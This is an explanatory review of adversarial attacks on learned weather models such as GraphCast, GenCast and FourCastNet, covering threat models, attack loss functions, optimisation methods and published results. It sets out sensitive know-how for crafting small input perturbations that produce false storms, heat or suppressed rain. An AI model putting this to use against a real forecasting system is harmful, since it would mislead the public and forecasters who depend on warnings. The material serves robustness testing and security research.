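# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on learned global weather models

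## Learned weather models and adversarial perturbations

A learned weather model, also called an emulator, is a neural network trained on about forty years of weather records to predict the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead. Conventional forecasting solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. A learned model instead encodes in its weights how one global weather state leads to the next, and it can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

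Such a model is differentiable, like the networks that label photographs, which means that a computer can calculate how much each number in the input affects any number in the output. For more than ten years, researchers have used this property to compute adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture that are too small to notice but make a network label it wrongly. The same calculation on a weather model yields a small change to the starting weather data that leads to a forecast someone chose beforehand, such as a storm where none will occur. People who test robustness run the calculation on archived weather, where they can compare the false forecast with the ordinary one and with the weather that followed.

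### The state and the ERA5 archive

The state is the set of values of all weather variables at all grid points at one time. A latitude-longitude grid with 0.25° spacing has 721 rows and 1,440 columns, or 1,038,240 points, which are about 28 km apart at the equator and much closer together near the poles. Each point has a few surface variables, such as air temperature at two metres, wind at ten metres and sea-level pressure, as well as variables at several levels of the atmosphere above. Meteorologists label these levels by pressure, in hectopascals (hPa). The 1000 hPa level is close to the ground, 500 hPa is at roughly 5.5 km, and 50 hPa is in the stratosphere. Typical variables at each level are temperature, humidity, eastward and northward wind, and geopotential, which measures how high the pressure level is.

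Weather variables have different units and very different magnitudes: sea-level pressure is near 100,000 pascals, while specific humidity is a few thousandths of a kilogram per kilogram. Models therefore standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 278.27 K and a standard deviation of 21.05 K for two-metre temperature in a coarse version of the global record. A change of 0.1 standardised units is then 2.1 K everywhere on the globe. That change would be unremarkable in a Siberian winter but a conspicuous error over a tropical ocean, where temperature hardly varies from day to day.

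Forecasting centres don't have measurements at every grid point, so they combine observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis to produce a new analysis, the best estimate of the current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) applied one such procedure to past decades to create the ERA5 archive, which gives an estimated global state for every hour at 0.25° resolution. The models discussed here were trained on ERA5, and the attack studies on them take their starting states from it.

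The dates used to test an attack matter because a model may behave differently on weather it was trained on. GenCast, one of the models attacked, was trained on data from 1979 to 2018. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) uses weather from 2022, outside that period, for its main experiments on GenCast. Two of the paper's three historical cases, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the European heat wave of 2006, fall within the training period.

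### From one step to a rollout

Write x₀ for the current state, x₋₁ for the one before it, and f for the network. A model with two input states makes one step like this:

x₁ = f(x₀, x₋₁)

In GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, each step covers six hours. An encoder maps the grid onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe, sixteen further layers pass information between the nodes, and a decoder maps the result back to the grid (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). The output is a change, which the model adds to x₀.

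A rollout forecasts further ahead by feeding the model's output back in as input, so x₂ = f(x₁, x₀), x₃ = f(x₂, x₁), and so on. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. The lead time is the interval from the start of the forecast to the time of interest. From the third step on, GraphCast's only inputs are its own predictions and values known in advance, such as the time of year and the incoming sunlight.

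Three models recur in the attack studies. The earliest, FourCastNet, needs only one input state and has 20 variables, chosen mainly to capture the processes that drive winds near the ground (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, *FourCastNet*, 2022). Google DeepMind's GraphCast is much larger, with five surface variables and six atmospheric ones at 37 pressure levels, so each grid point has 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 values. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, produces each forecast step by repeatedly refining random noise, so runs from the same start differ, and a set of runs shows the range of possible weather. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GenCast*, 2023) found it more skilful than ECMWF's ensemble forecast on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses GenCast as the baseline for a later probabilistic model, FGN.

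| Model | Input states | Variables per grid point | Values in one state at 0.25° | Time step | Usual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 1 | 20 | about 20.8 million | 6 hours | 7 days |
| GraphCast | 2 | 227 | about 235.7 million | 6 hours | 10 days |
| GenCast | 2 | 84 | about 87.2 million | 12 hours | 15 days |

Most attacks run on smaller versions of the weather models. Imgrund and colleagues used GenCast at 1°, with 65,160 grid points and over five million values per state. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, used GraphCast at 1° with 13 pressure levels, or about 5.4 million values in each of its two input states. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), however, attacked FourCastNet at full size in *Forecasting Fails*.

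The "FourCastNet" in the FABLE study is a retrained network that handles a single variable on a grid of 2,048 points. It takes twelve past time steps and outputs the next twelve directly, without a rollout. A result on that network is evidence about the architecture and the attack method, but only weak evidence about the 20-variable global model of the same name.

### Gradients with respect to the input

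To train a network, a computer runs an input through it and measures the error of the output. It then uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, to find how the error would change with each weight. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes how the same backward pass, with the weights held fixed, can find how the error would change with a small change in each input value. For a starting state with five million values, this gradient is an array of the same shape, so it can be plotted as a set of weather maps showing where, and in which variable, a small change would change the error most.

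Meteorologists computed such gradients long before they had neural networks. They used adjoint models, which accompany a physical forecast model and carry sensitivities backwards in time. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), an adjoint gives the gradient of one forecast quantity with respect to a very large input, and the computation required depends mainly on how much the forecast itself requires. The main difficulty was that the adjoint had to be derived and coded by hand. In PyTorch or JAX, the software used to write modern networks, computing the gradient takes a single function call, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025).

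The gradients used to attack a weather model can also be used to improve its forecasts. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used gradients to adjust GraphCast's starting states so that its forecasts followed the real weather more closely. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average over 732 start times. When they started Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted states, the average improvement peaked at 21%, on day four. Much of the adjustment evidently suited GraphCast more than it corrected the estimate of the atmosphere. An attacker follows the same procedure but uses a false forecast as the target instead of the real weather.

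### The attacks on classifiers

A classifier scores each possible class and picks the one with the highest score. Let L(x, c) be a loss that is small when the network assigns input x to class c. The attacker wants a small perturbation δ that makes the network assign x + δ to the wrong class c.

The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014, takes a single step:

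δ = −ε · sign(∇L(x, c))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and ε is the budget, the most that any one input value may change. The sign function keeps only whether each component is positive or negative. The formula follows from a linear approximation, in which a small δ changes the loss by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at input i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is lowest when every δᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to gᵢ. To push the network away from the true class y and toward any other class, the attacker uses y in the loss and puts a plus sign in front.

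The approximation also explains why such small perturbations can have a large effect. Suppose all n components of the gradient have the same size g. A perturbation that changes each input by ε along the gradient changes the loss by nεg, because every input contributes in the same direction. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical change is √n · εg. With ten million inputs, the first change is about 3,000 times the second. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Arif and colleagues make this contrast for FourCastNet, whose average forecast over many noisy initial conditions stays close to the forecast without noise. This is a weak test of robustness, though, because deviations in the individual forecasts can cancel in the average.

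Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, with a fresh gradient each time:

δₖ₊₁ = P[δₖ − α · sign(∇L(x + δₖ, c))]

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection P brings the perturbation back within the budget after each step. When the budget limits each value separately, the projection clips each value, so with ε = 0.1, 0.13 becomes 0.10. Taking repeated steps helps because the linear approximation holds only near the point where the gradient was computed. The original PGD starts from a random perturbation, but Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, started from zero after finding in preliminary tests that a random start made no significant difference.

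Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem round in 2017. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that does the job:

minimise ‖δ‖² + λ · max(M(x + δ), −κ)

M is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class c. While another class leads, M is positive and minimising the second term narrows the gap. Once class c leads by the margin κ, the second term stops changing and the optimiser only reduces the size of δ. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest λ for which the attack succeeds.

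### When the output is a forecast

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but a forecast is a continuous field with no such boundary between right and wrong. An attack might change the predicted wind by one metre per second or by thirty. Because forecasts have no equivalent of M, the gap between class scores, the Carlini-Wagner form has no natural stopping point, and the tester must set a threshold for success.

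The attacker must also specify the false forecast they want. Naming a class is enough for a classifier, but the target for a weather model could be a complete global field, a high wind speed over one city, or a different cyclone track. Each kind of target needs its own attack loss, which is the function the optimiser minimises.

Image pixels all share one scale, but a weather state mixes variables measured in kelvins, pascals and metres per second. A single perturbation limit ε therefore makes sense only if the variables are standardised. Otherwise, each variable needs its own limit.

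An attacker adds the perturbation once, to the initial input, and the model carries it through every later step of the rollout. If the model takes two input states, δ has two parts, one for each. A two-day GenCast forecast takes four steps, and the longest GraphCast forecasts in the cyclone study by Deng, Santos and colleagues take 38. Over these steps, a perturbation can grow, as small differences do in the real atmosphere, or die out. Vonich and Hakim warn that learned models remove fine-grained noise from the starting state, sometimes within the first step.

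With Fₙ(x) for the forecast after n steps from the input state or states x, and A for the attack loss, the general problem is:

minimise A(Fₙ(x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the tester's chosen measure of size. A mask, an array of zeros and ones, may also restrict which variables or grid points δ can change. This is the PGD formulation, which sets a limit on the size of δ and then tests how close the forecast can get to the false one. FABLE, the cyclone study and the attack on GenCast all use this formulation, with different measures of size.

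### Untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted attacks

For classifiers, researchers distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular class. Heinrich and colleagues argue that this distinction does not carry over to continuous outputs and propose three categories.

An untargeted attack makes the forecast as bad as possible by maximising a loss L(Fₙ(x + δ), y), where y is what really happened. The attacker has no control over the size of the error and may produce a forecast so odd that anyone would reject it. Deng and colleagues, in FABLE, define untargeted attacks using the model's own unperturbed forecast instead of y. The two definitions can give different values for the same case, because distance from the truth includes the error the model would have made without the attack. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical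 Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) uses a closely related method to study how far ahead cyclones are predictable. It applies projected gradients to FuXi, another learned model, to find the starting perturbation of a cyclone that makes the forecast diverge most.

A semi-targeted attack also maximises the error, but the resulting forecast must meet certain conditions. In the version that Heinrich and colleagues tested, every predicted value must lie between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. PGD has no direct way to enforce a condition on the output, so they subtract from the loss a penalty that grows as the forecast moves further outside the bounds, with a weight of 1,000. They also call an attack semi-targeted if it pushes the forecast as far as possible in one direction. That definition covers the example Imgrund and colleagues use to explain their loss, an attack that drives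 the predicted wind over London as high as possible, even though it aims at a specific place and variable.

A targeted attack minimises L(Fₙ(x + δ), z) to bring the forecast as close as possible to a chosen false forecast z. It gives the attacker the most control and is the easiest to score, because the distance from the resulting forecast to z measures its success.

### From wind power to global models

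This research began with wind power forecasting. Heinrich and colleagues attacked two networks, one that predicts output for single wind farms and one that predicts it for all of Germany from weather maps. On their robustness scale from 0 to 1, the map-based network scored below 0.10 and the other above 0.78. Attacks on weather models themselves followed in 2025. FABLE attacked a North American model and the small retrained FourCastNet. Imgrund and colleagues, who call theirs the first attack on AI-based weather forecasting, presented their method for GenCast at a computer security conference that October. Deng, Santos and colleagues targeted cyclone tracks in GraphCast forecasts, and Arif and colleagues attacked the full FourCastNet with perturbations confined to one variable or one region. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses the same kind of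 search for a different purpose. It looks for changes to the starting weather that could occur in the real atmosphere and would alter GenCast's rain forecasts, and distinguishes these from adversarial perturbations that exploit artefacts of the model.

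## What the test assumes about access, inputs and timing

Before running the optimisation, a tester has to decide what the imagined attacker knows, which data they can change, and when they can change it. Security researchers call this set of assumptions a threat model. Two tests with the same weather model, attack loss and budget can support different conclusions if they assume different attackers.

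### Access to the model

The attacks on FourCastNet, GraphCast and GenCast all assume white-box access, which means the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access can only supply inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, the attacker might know how the developers trained the model but not have its weights.

Most weather models are public, so assuming white-box access is less generous here than in the many fields where companies keep their models private. Deng and colleagues note in FABLE that the developers of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet, Microsoft's Aurora, and IBM and NASA's Prithvi-WxC have all released architectures and trained weights. Anyone can download these models and compute exact gradients. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt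 and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper in ECMWF's library, also calls white-box access "generally realistic" for weather models.

FABLE gives a second reason for the assumption, that white-box tests examine the worst case. If a thorough search with exact gradients finds no harmful perturbation within the budget, an attacker who knows less is unlikely to find one. A successful search shows that a harmful perturbation exists for those weights, but not how likely an attacker is to be able to use it.

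The weights in the test must also be the weights in use. If a forecasting centre retrains a public model on its own data, gradients from the public copy only approximate those of the centre's version. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model also works on another. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* tests this by using the method of Imgrund and colleagues to compute perturbations that remove heavy rain from GenCast forecasts, then adding the same perturbations to GraphCast's input. On average, the perturbations cut the rain in the target area by 95% in GenCast and by 48% in GraphCast. The share of extreme-rain grid points that fell below the threshold for extreme rain was 100% in GenCast and 81% in GraphCast.

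About half of the effect therefore transferred to the second model. The two models share a developer and a training archive, so a less closely related model might respond less. Vonich and Hakim saw a similar reduction in effect when they started Pangu-Weather from states adjusted for GraphCast.

An attacker without a copy of the model would have to learn from its outputs alone, which usually takes thousands of queries. This would be slow because forecasting systems run on a fixed schedule. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that even 1,000 queries, very few for a black-box attack, would take 500 days on a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours. A six-hour schedule would halve the time, but the weather would still change between forecasts, so the attacker could never compare two outputs from the same starting state.

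Imgrund and colleagues consider two ways around this. The attacker could look for a universal perturbation, which works at many different start times, or train a surrogate on the closed model's forecasts to imitate it. They expect training a surrogate to also be slow, because the attacker can't choose the surrogate's training inputs.

These limits apply to a live system, whereas a tester with a copy of the model can query it thousands of times from a single archived state. A black-box attack that succeeds under those conditions shows that the model is vulnerable to a search without gradients, but not that anyone could run the search against a forecasting centre.

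The term "black box" can also mislead. In their cyclone study, Deng and colleagues treat GraphCast as a white box and the tracker TempestExtremes as a black box. TempestExtremes is open-source, so anyone can read its rules, but those rules provide no usable gradient.

### The point of entry

In principle, an attacker with access could change the raw observations, the analysis that an assimilation system makes from them, or the finished forecast, which programs such as cyclone trackers then process.

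Nearly all the studies change the analysis, which is the weather model's input, mainly for practical reasons. Backpropagation through the model ends there, and ERA5 supplies an analysis for any past date. To test a change in the observations, a tester would also need to run a full assimilation system and rerun it for each new version of the perturbation.

Descriptions of these attacks don't always make clear which array the optimiser changed, so a reader assessing a study needs to check. Arif and colleagues' diagram shows the attacker interfering during data collection, but in their experiments they perturb FourCastNet's gridded starting state. The cyclone study refers to GraphCast's gridded input as weather observations. Imgrund and colleagues call their altered inputs "adversarial observations", though in their threat model the attacker changes the grid that assimilation produces.

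The difference matters because an altered observation has only a partial effect on the analysis. In its simplest form, assimilation follows this equation:

xₐ = x_b + K(y − Hx_b)

Here xₐ is the analysis, y holds the observations, and x_b is the background, the short forecast from the previous analysis. H converts the background into the values the instruments should have reported. K, the Kalman gain, determines how much each mismatch between observation and background changes each value in the state. If someone changes the observations by η, the analysis changes by Kη.

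Suppose ten thermometers and the background all estimate the temperature at one point, with independent errors of the same typical size. Each of the eleven estimates has a weight of 1/11, so an error of 1 K in one thermometer changes the analysis by only 0.09 K. Data assimilation also spreads the effect of each observation over neighbouring grid points and related variables, in patterns that depend on the expected errors. An optimiser that works on the analysis can adjust each of several million values separately, so some of the perturbations it finds may be impossible to produce by changing the available observations.

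Forecasting centres also check observations before using them. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF compares observations with the background at the same time and place, looks for anomalies, and decides whether to correct the data or stop using them. An altered observation may therefore have less effect than the equation implies, or none.

Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would control only observations, and that perturbing the analysis might look like a purely theoretical exercise. They respond that they allow the attacker to add only very small noise with an average of zero, and that they base the limit on its size on a cautious estimate of one satellite's influence. They add that their statistical detection test assumes a defender who knows far more about the errors in the data than any real defender does.

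This reply addresses the size of the perturbation but not its pattern. A budget limits how much each variable may change overall, but it doesn't ensure that some set of altered observations would produce that exact change in the analysis. Settling the question would require passing altered observations through an assimilation system, which the study doesn't do. Its results are good evidence that GenCast is sensitive to small changes in its input, but much weaker evidence that someone who controlled a few observations could cause those changes.

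An attacker might instead change the finished forecast. The cyclone study calls this a downstream attack, unlike an upstream attack, which changes GraphCast's input. A downstream attack tests only the tracker run on the forecast, so its success is not evidence that GraphCast is vulnerable.

### Models that forecast directly from observations

Some newer models do not use the analysis. In ECMWF's approach, AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), the network learns only from observations and takes observations as input. GraphDOP, an early version, has an encoder that combines satellite and ground measurements into an internal representation of the atmosphere, which the rest of the network advances in time.

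A differentiable network then weighs the observations against each other. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* applies a standard diagnostic that estimates how much each observation improved or worsened a forecast. In a conventional system, this calculation has to include K to get from the analysis back to the observations. GraphDOP doesn't need that step, because backpropagation leads straight to the individual measurements. In one case, the paper maps how a forecast of surface pressure in Ireland depended on single satellite readings before a storm in November 2022. For the one-day forecast, the readings that mattered most were just west of Ireland, where the storm was. For longer forecasts, they were further west.

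The paper uses these gradients to understand the model, but an attack would need the same gradients. Imgrund and colleagues cite this development to defend their threat model, because an attacker could optimise the observations directly and the objection about assimilation would no longer apply. The attacker would still need the model's weights and a way to alter its input.

AI-DOP no longer runs only on archived cases. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes a prototype that runs every day on observations as they arrive. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, then starts its forecast. Two versions run in parallel, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km. Both use only some of the available observation types, including satellite soundings and reports from weather stations, ships, balloons and aircraft.

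A robustness test on such a model would need a different set-up from one on GenCast. The mask would select observation types, places and time windows instead of variables on a complete global grid. Each type of measurement would need its own budget, because a satellite radiance and a ship's pressure reading have different units and errors. The tester would also have to decide how to treat missing data. The prototype has to handle gaps and delays, whereas a research archive can be more complete than the data available on the day. AI-DOP first places its observations on a grid, so even here a perturbation to the model's input may differ slightly from a change to one instrument's report.

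### What the ECMWF-hosted white paper covers

ECMWF also runs its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which takes an analysis as its input. The white paper by Mahendran and colleagues discusses both AIFS and adversarial attacks, but it contains no attack on AIFS or test of its robustness. Eviden, a technology company, produced the paper for the European Union's Destination Earth programme. Two ECMWF staff members reviewed it, but the paper carries a disclaimer that ECMWF gives no warranty for its contents.

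Mahendran and colleagues discuss AIFS mainly in the part about explaining forecasts. They call it a "black box", meaning that people can't easily follow how it reaches a prediction. The term doesn't refer to an attacker's access here. They also contrast AIFS with AI-DOP, whose forecasts can be explained by referring to particular observations, whereas explanations of AIFS forecasts refer to variables on the analysis grid.

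Their chapter on attacks summarises the work on GenCast. They report no attacks on AI weather models outside theoretical settings, and note that an attacker would normally have to breach secured systems to change the input. They think publishing a model's weights makes a perturbation easier to compute but usually doesn't remove the need for that breach.

They also argue that conventional models are much harder to attack, because finding a suitable perturbation would take too much time and computing. It does take more of both, but gradients can be computed for conventional models too, and ECMWF's own assimilation system uses an adjoint to do so. With a learned model, anyone who can download the weights can compute them.

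AIFS shares features with the models that researchers have attacked, including a gridded analysis as input and, like GraphCast, a graph-based design. These similarities are a good reason to test AIFS, but the white paper doesn't report a result for it.

### Which states change, and when

The studies also differ in how much of the input they allow the attacker to change.

| Study | Model | What the attacker changes |
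|---|---|---|
| Arif and colleagues | FourCastNet | The single starting state |
| Deng and colleagues, FABLE | Retrained FourCastNet and a North American model | Every time step in the input window |
| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast | Both input states |
| *Guided Diffusion Sampling* | GenCast | Only the later input state, which is itself a forecast |

GenCast's two input states are 12 hours apart, so an attacker who changes both has to interfere with two successive analyses. The optimiser treats the two changes as independent. In a working system, a change to the first analysis would also alter the second, because the second uses a short forecast started from the first. Tests on archived states leave out this effect.

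A harder problem for the attacker is that the perturbation has to be ready before the current state is known. In an archived test, x₀ and x₋₁ are both available from the start. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could predict them from the two states before:

x̃₋₁ = f(x₋₂, x₋₃)

x̃₀ = f(x̃₋₁, x₋₂)

The attacker would compute δ for these predicted states but add it to the real ones. With GenCast, x̃₋₁ is a 12-hour forecast and x̃₀ a 24-hour forecast, so both contain errors that might make the perturbation less effective. Imgrund and colleagues don't report how much less. Their published algorithm starts from x₀ and x₋₁ themselves, and their ablation study, which tests what each part of the method contributes, doesn't cover the use of predicted states. A tester can measure the difference on archived data by computing δ from the predicted states, adding it to the archived ones,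 and comparing the result with that of an attack computed from the archived states.

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* makes a related criticism, that the attack on GenCast assumes the input can be changed without delay. The paper studies deliberate changes to the real atmosphere, which take time to prepare, so it applies the perturbation one step later, to a forecast state. Computing time is a small part of any delay. The paper's version of the GenCast attack took about 14 seconds per event, for a forecast one 12-hour step ahead.

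Finally, forecasting centres regularly replace their forecasts with new ones. In their main experiments, Imgrund and colleagues alter the input two days before the target time. With a new GenCast forecast every 12 hours, users would receive further forecasts for the same time 36, 24 and 12 hours ahead. The 36-hour forecast would still have the altered x₀ as one of its two inputs. The later two would start from new analyses, which would contain only whatever part of the alteration the assimilation system had carried over. The false storm might therefore appear in one or two forecasts and then vanish, perhaps before anyone had acted on it.

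Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to keep up the interference until people had made their decisions. They also suggest that repeated changes might reinforce each other, since each analysis retains information from earlier ones, but they tested neither. More frequent forecasts would replace a false one sooner. According to ECMWF, AI-DOP could in principle produce a new forecast every hour or half-hour. Because its input covers the previous 30 hours, however, one faulty observation could affect many successive forecasts before it dropped out.

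A tester can examine part of this on archived data by running the later forecasts from unaltered ERA5 states and recording when the false event disappears. The archived states contain no trace of the perturbation, so the false event would probably disappear sooner in this test than in an operational system.

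## Writing a false forecast as a loss function

After deciding what the attacker can change, the tester must express the false forecast as an attack loss, A. The optimiser uses no other description of the goal. If A depends only on the temperature in one box, nothing stops the attack from changing the forecast elsewhere. The forecast may also end up far colder than the tester intended if A keeps falling with every further degree of cooling.

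Testers have written the loss in two main ways. They either compare the whole forecast with a complete target state, or select a region and compute a number from it, such as the lowest wind speed.

### A complete target state

If the false forecast z is a complete state, the simplest loss adds up the squared differences between the model's forecast and z:

A(δ) = ‖Fₙ(x + δ) − z‖²

Arif and colleagues use this loss in their method, WAAPO (Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization).

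The first test sets no limit on the perturbation, which can change all 20 variables everywhere. FourCastNet starts from an ERA5 state from 2018 and makes a 24-hour forecast in four steps. The attack tries to make that forecast match the state 120 hours after the start. The optimiser runs for 1,000 iterations.

The evidence from this test is mostly maps. One map shows the temperature difference between the perturbed forecast and the target, and another shows the difference between that forecast and the true weather at 24 hours. The first is paler, which means the forecast is closer to the target than to the truth. Arif and colleagues give no error figure for the forecast and show only one starting date. They also don't show how far the unperturbed forecast was from the target, so a reader can't tell how far the attack moved it. The true state at 24 hours and the target are exactly four days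 apart, so they share a season and time of day, and their global temperature maps would look broadly alike without any attack.

A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the fraction of the gap that the attack closed:

1 − ‖Fₙ(x + δ) − z‖ / ‖Fₙ(x) − z‖

The result is 0 if the attack made no difference and 1 if the forecast matches the target exactly.

Even a result near 1 would be weak evidence of vulnerability in this test, because δ has no limit. The optimiser could replace the starting state with the weather of four days later. FourCastNet, working correctly, would then produce a 24-hour forecast close to the 120-hour state. Arif and colleagues don't report the size of the perturbation, so it is unclear how close the optimiser came to this solution. They call the unconstrained attack naive and impractical, since a meteorologist could readily notice the altered data, and go on to versions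 with masks and smoothness penalties.

The plain sum of squares also gives too much weight to high latitudes. On a latitude-longitude grid, half of the points lie poleward of 45°, but they cover only 29% of the Earth's surface. Vonich and Hakim correct for this when they adjust GraphCast's starting states to improve its forecasts. Their loss, which GraphCast's developers also used for training, averages this quantity over all grid points i and time steps:

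Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ aᵢ (forecastᵢⱼ − targetᵢⱼ)²

Here aᵢ is the area of grid cell i, wⱼ is a weight for the pressure level of variable j, and sⱼ rescales the variable according to how much it normally changes between time steps. In 36 cases, adjusting the starting states cut this loss by 79% on average over ten days. There is no comparable figure for the WAAPO test.

Vonich and Hakim compare the forecast with the target at every step, whereas WAAPO's squared distance covers only the final step. A loss on the final step alone does not constrain the earlier ones, so a false storm could appear without the build-up a forecaster would expect.

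### Editing the ordinary forecast

A tester can also create the target z by editing the model's own unperturbed forecast instead of taking z from another date. Deng and colleagues do this in FABLE. For temperature, they choose a grid point and a time and shift the forecast there by 9 to 10 K, upwards if the forecast value is below the dataset's median and downwards otherwise. The shift fades with distance from the chosen point and with time before and after the chosen moment, which keeps sharp edges out of the target. Everywhere else, z equals the unperturbed forecast.

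Because this loss covers the whole grid, any change outside the chosen region counts as an error. Suppose the tester asks for 10 K of warming at nine points in a single temperature field on a 1° grid, which has 65,160 points. If the attack doesn't change the forecast at all, the loss is 9 × 10² = 900. A change of 0.12 K at all the other points adds about the same amount. The optimiser will therefore produce less warming than requested to avoid small changes worldwide, unless the tester gives the target region more weight.

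Deng and colleagues attacked temperature forecasts from their small retrained FourCastNet with several methods and reported the errors inside and outside the target region separately. Standard PGD left a total error of 0.69 standardised units inside the region and 36.6 outside. Minimising the same distance with the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step size for each input value, left 0.63 inside and 14.5 outside. The change outside the region therefore depends on the search method as well as the loss. It was small in both cases, because the network's output has more than 24,000 values and a total of 36.6 is an average of about 0.03 K.

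In Deng and colleagues' tests on a North American rainfall model, a larger budget moved the forecast closer to the target inside the region but further from the ordinary forecast outside it.

The networks in the FABLE study each predict a single variable, which makes the target easy to edit. In GraphCast or GenCast, a heat wave normally comes with changes in pressure, wind and humidity. If the tester edits only the temperature in z, the loss penalises those changes. The tester would have to edit the other variables to match, or leave them out of the sum.

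### A number computed from a region

Imgrund and colleagues avoid the need for a complete target. They build the attack loss from two functions:

A = V(S(forecast))

The spatial function S selects grid points, and the variable function V turns the weather at those points into one number. In their London wind example, the two functions are:

S: all grid points from 51° to 52° N and from 1° W to 1° E

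V: −min √(u² + v²)

The eastward wind is u and the northward wind is v, so the square root is the wind speed at one point. V is the negative of the lowest speed in the box, because the optimiser minimises A and the attacker wants the wind to rise. If A is −12, the forecast wind is at least 12 m/s at every selected point. On a 1° grid, the box contains six points.

The tester could instead use the mean speed in the box or the speed at a single point. The invented forecasts below show how much this choice matters, with speeds listed from west to east.

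| Forecast | Speeds at 52° N (m/s) | Speeds at 51° N (m/s) | Minimum | Mean | Point at 51° N, 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 8, 7 | 5, 9, 7 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Violent wind at one point | 6, 8, 7 | 5, 39, 7 | 5 | 12 | 39 |
| Strong wind throughout | 11, 12, 11 | 10, 12, 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

With the minimum, strong wind throughout the box scores best, and violent wind at one point scores no better than the ordinary forecast. The violent wind scores best with both the mean and the single-point version, even though five of the six points haven't changed. A tester who wants a regional storm should therefore use the minimum, or check the whole map after using one of the others.

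The three versions also have different gradients. With the mean, all six speeds contribute equally, but with the minimum, only the point with the weakest wind contributes. The optimiser therefore first raises the wind at the point with 5 m/s. When that passes 6 m/s, the gradient switches to the point that is now the weakest, so the search may need more steps.

At any one point, the gradient of wind speed points in the direction the wind already blows, so following it strengthens the wind in that direction. If u is 3 m/s and v is 4 m/s, the speed is 5 m/s. A small increase in u raises the speed by 0.6 times that increase, and a small increase in v raises it by 0.8 times.

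Other studies use the mean as the loss. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* averages rainfall over the 25 grid points within 2° of a chosen point, at 1° resolution.

An average can also cover several days. Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, looked for a more severe version of the heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. They weren't attacking a forecast; they wanted to know how extreme such an event could physically become. They used NeuralGCM, a differentiable model that combines a conventional solver for atmospheric physics with a neural network, and minimised this loss:

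A = β · T_ref / T̄ + Σᵢ λᵢ (Δxᵢ / x_ref,ᵢ)²

T̄ is the mean temperature near the ground over the region during the last five days of an 11-day run, and T_ref is a fixed reference temperature. The first term falls as T̄ rises. The second grows with the changes Δxᵢ to the starting state, each divided by a typical value of the variable. This penalty replaces a fixed limit on the size of the changes. The constants β and λᵢ set the balance.

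The search produced a heatwave up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme of 75 randomly varied runs, and it strengthened the stalled high-pressure pattern that accompanies severe heat. One hot grid point at one moment would hardly change a five-day regional average, so a loss based on that average favours a persistent weather pattern over an isolated error.

### False extremes at 100 populated places

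Imgrund and colleagues chose the single-point version for their main experiment on GenCast. They drew 100 sites at random from the 1,000 most populous urban centres in a global database, including Suez, Leipzig, Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. They gave each site a random target time in 2022 and ran separate attacks to raise the forecast wind speed at ten metres, temperature at two metres and rainfall over 12 hours.

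The attacks changed the input of the 1° version of GenCast two days before the target time. Because GenCast's forecasts vary from run to run, the researchers ran five for each attack and took the median. A median above a threshold means at least three of the five forecasts exceeded it. The researchers repeated the attacks with budgets from 0.02% to 0.25% of the usual error of a short forecast.

To decide what counts as extreme, they used ERA5 to calculate each variable's average at every grid point for each day of the year. They then found the largest departure from that average in each year at each grid point. They took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima and averaged it over all grid points, which gave one global threshold per variable.

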